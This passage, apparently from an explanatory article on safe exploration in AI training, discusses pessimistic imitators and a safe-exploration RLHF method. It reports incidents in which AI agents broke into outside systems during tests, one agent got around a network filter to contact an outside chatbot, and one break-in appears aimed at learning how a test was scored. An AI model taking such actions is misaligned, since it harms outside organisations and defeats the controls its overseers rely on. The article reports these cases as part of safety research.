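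Another reply is that the theorem proves only that a high-reward policy with a small divergence from the imitator exists, and real training might never find it. This is fair for today's models but less reassuring for better optimizers. It also doesn't answer the narrower objection, which the experiment supports, that a small divergence from an imitator doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour.

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. Suppose three hypotheses give a dangerous action probabilities of 1 percent, 0.1 percent and 0, and give a safe action the rest. The imitator then gives the dangerous action a probability of 0 and the safe one 99 percent, and it asks a person what to do in the remaining 1 percent of cases. An agent with a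 finite budget for diverging from this imitator cannot take the dangerous action, because the imitator never does.

This works as long as the true description of the people is among the hypotheses the imitator keeps. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, so the proposal has no experimental support yet. It would also limit an agent whose best ideas might never occur to people.

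### Trials that reach real systems

Much of this matters more because training and testing in 2026 did not always take place in a closed simulation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on OpenAI agents that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly. OpenAI said that an agent in a training run later got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot.

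OpenAI reports pausing part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and Anthropic reports suspending its riskier training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

These incidents are not evidence that exploration bonuses lead agents to attack real systems. METR judged that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, an aim that training for high scores alone could also produce. But the incidents do show that an untested action in training or testing can have consequences that a reset cannot undo. *Learning to Explore* (2026), which presents a method for making language-model agents explore more, warns that exploration without enough constraints could amplify risks in real systems.

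*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets limits on harm that apply throughout training to every version of the model that runs, including the slightly altered versions that the method tries out to collect feedback. For each limit, the method adds η ln m to the helpfulness that it maximises, where m is the margin by which the model stays within the limit and η is a constant. The slope of ln m is 1/m, so the push away from the limit is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.01 as at 0.1. The method estimates m from human judgments and uses a lower confidence bound on it, which strengthens the push when there are few judgments.

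In the experiments, which included a language-model task, the model stayed within its limits throughout training. A standard method crossed them repeatedly, though it came closer to the best possible reward. The guarantee holds with high probability, but it concerns average harm and requires a starting model that already meets every limit and raters who recognise the harm when they see it. It also requires many human judgments. One term in the bound on their number grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so doubling the parameters makes that term 32 times as large.
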